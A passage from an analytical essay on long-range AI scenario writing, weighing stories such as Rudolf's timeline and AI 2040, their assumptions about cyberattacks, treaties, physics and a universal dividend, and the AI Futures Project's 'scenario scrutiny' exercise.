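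An early assumption about something other than timing can have the same effect. Mr Beastly's *An Alternate History of the Future, 2025-2040* accepts Rudolf's story until 2026, when anyone with an AI subscription can attack old software much more easily. In a comment on the original, Mr Beastly calculated that 100,000 AI chips could find and fix a million faults in 100 minutes, if each fault took one chip ten minutes. But people would still have to approve the repairs and install them on bank mainframes, phones and factory equipment. The internet survives in Rudolf's story, but Mr Beastly doubted that it could keep working in the meantime. If it failed, the digital economy that Rudolf describes in 2027 might never develop.

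Over such long periods, asking which decisions lead to which future becomes more useful than asking for a date. The Centre for Future Generations says long-range AI scenarios are difficult because of feedback loops and high-stakes decisions. In *AI 2040*, one treaty delays superintelligence by ten years. This is nearly as large a shift as in the simplified version of Cotra's calculation, where faster progress in algorithms brought the date forward by 11 years. Forecasters can measure how fast algorithms improve, but they have no comparable trend for whether two governments will sign a treaty.

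### Useful exercise or fiction?

The AI Futures Project argues for writing scenarios mainly because they expose weak plans. It asks people to write a detailed, plausible story in which their favourite policy succeeds, a test it calls "scenario scrutiny". Someone proposing a ban on large training runs, for instance, would have to explain who inspects the data centres, what happens when a country refuses, and how the ban ends. The group compares this to US military war games over Taiwan, which can reveal a shortage of ammunition even though nobody expects a real war to unfold the same way.

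Writers can learn from their own scenarios too. For *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, romeo (2025) spent three Sundays writing down the future he considered most likely. This made him look into details he had neglected, and by the time he published the story he no longer fully agreed with parts of it. Rudolf's readers also benefited from his saying what AI still couldn't do in the early 2030s, which let one of them ask why companies would have failed to teach it those skills by then.

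A writer who covers fifteen years of technology, economics, war and culture has to invent things outside their expertise. Rudolf has AI help unify the two main theories of physics in 2028. A reader objected that physicists already have plenty of candidate theories but can't choose between them, because the experiments would need energies far beyond any foreseeable machine. Rudolf replied that he wasn't an expert and that his story mentions the shortage of data. The physics mistake has little effect on the rest of the scenario, but a similar mistake about robots or elections would have a large one.

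These scenarios are also nearly impossible to score as forecasts. If the US and China never sign the treaty, nobody can check whether Plan A's dividend would have reached $1.6 million in 2035. Alexander himself calls the middle of the plan a "pleasant fantasy", although the group has published an economic model to support it. It's reasonable to use such a story to find out what a treaty would need, but its figures for 2035 depend on many untested assumptions.

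*AI 2040* doesn't yet fully pass its own test. *A short summary of AI 2040* strongly supports the plan but says it has too little on how robots would automate physical work and on what would happen if AI improved more slowly than expected. In Jensen's 2040, the US and China would have spent a decade inspecting each other's data centres to contain a technology about as disruptive as the internet. Voters would have been promised a dividend that the economy couldn't pay for, and both governments would have good reasons to leave the treaty just before it was needed.
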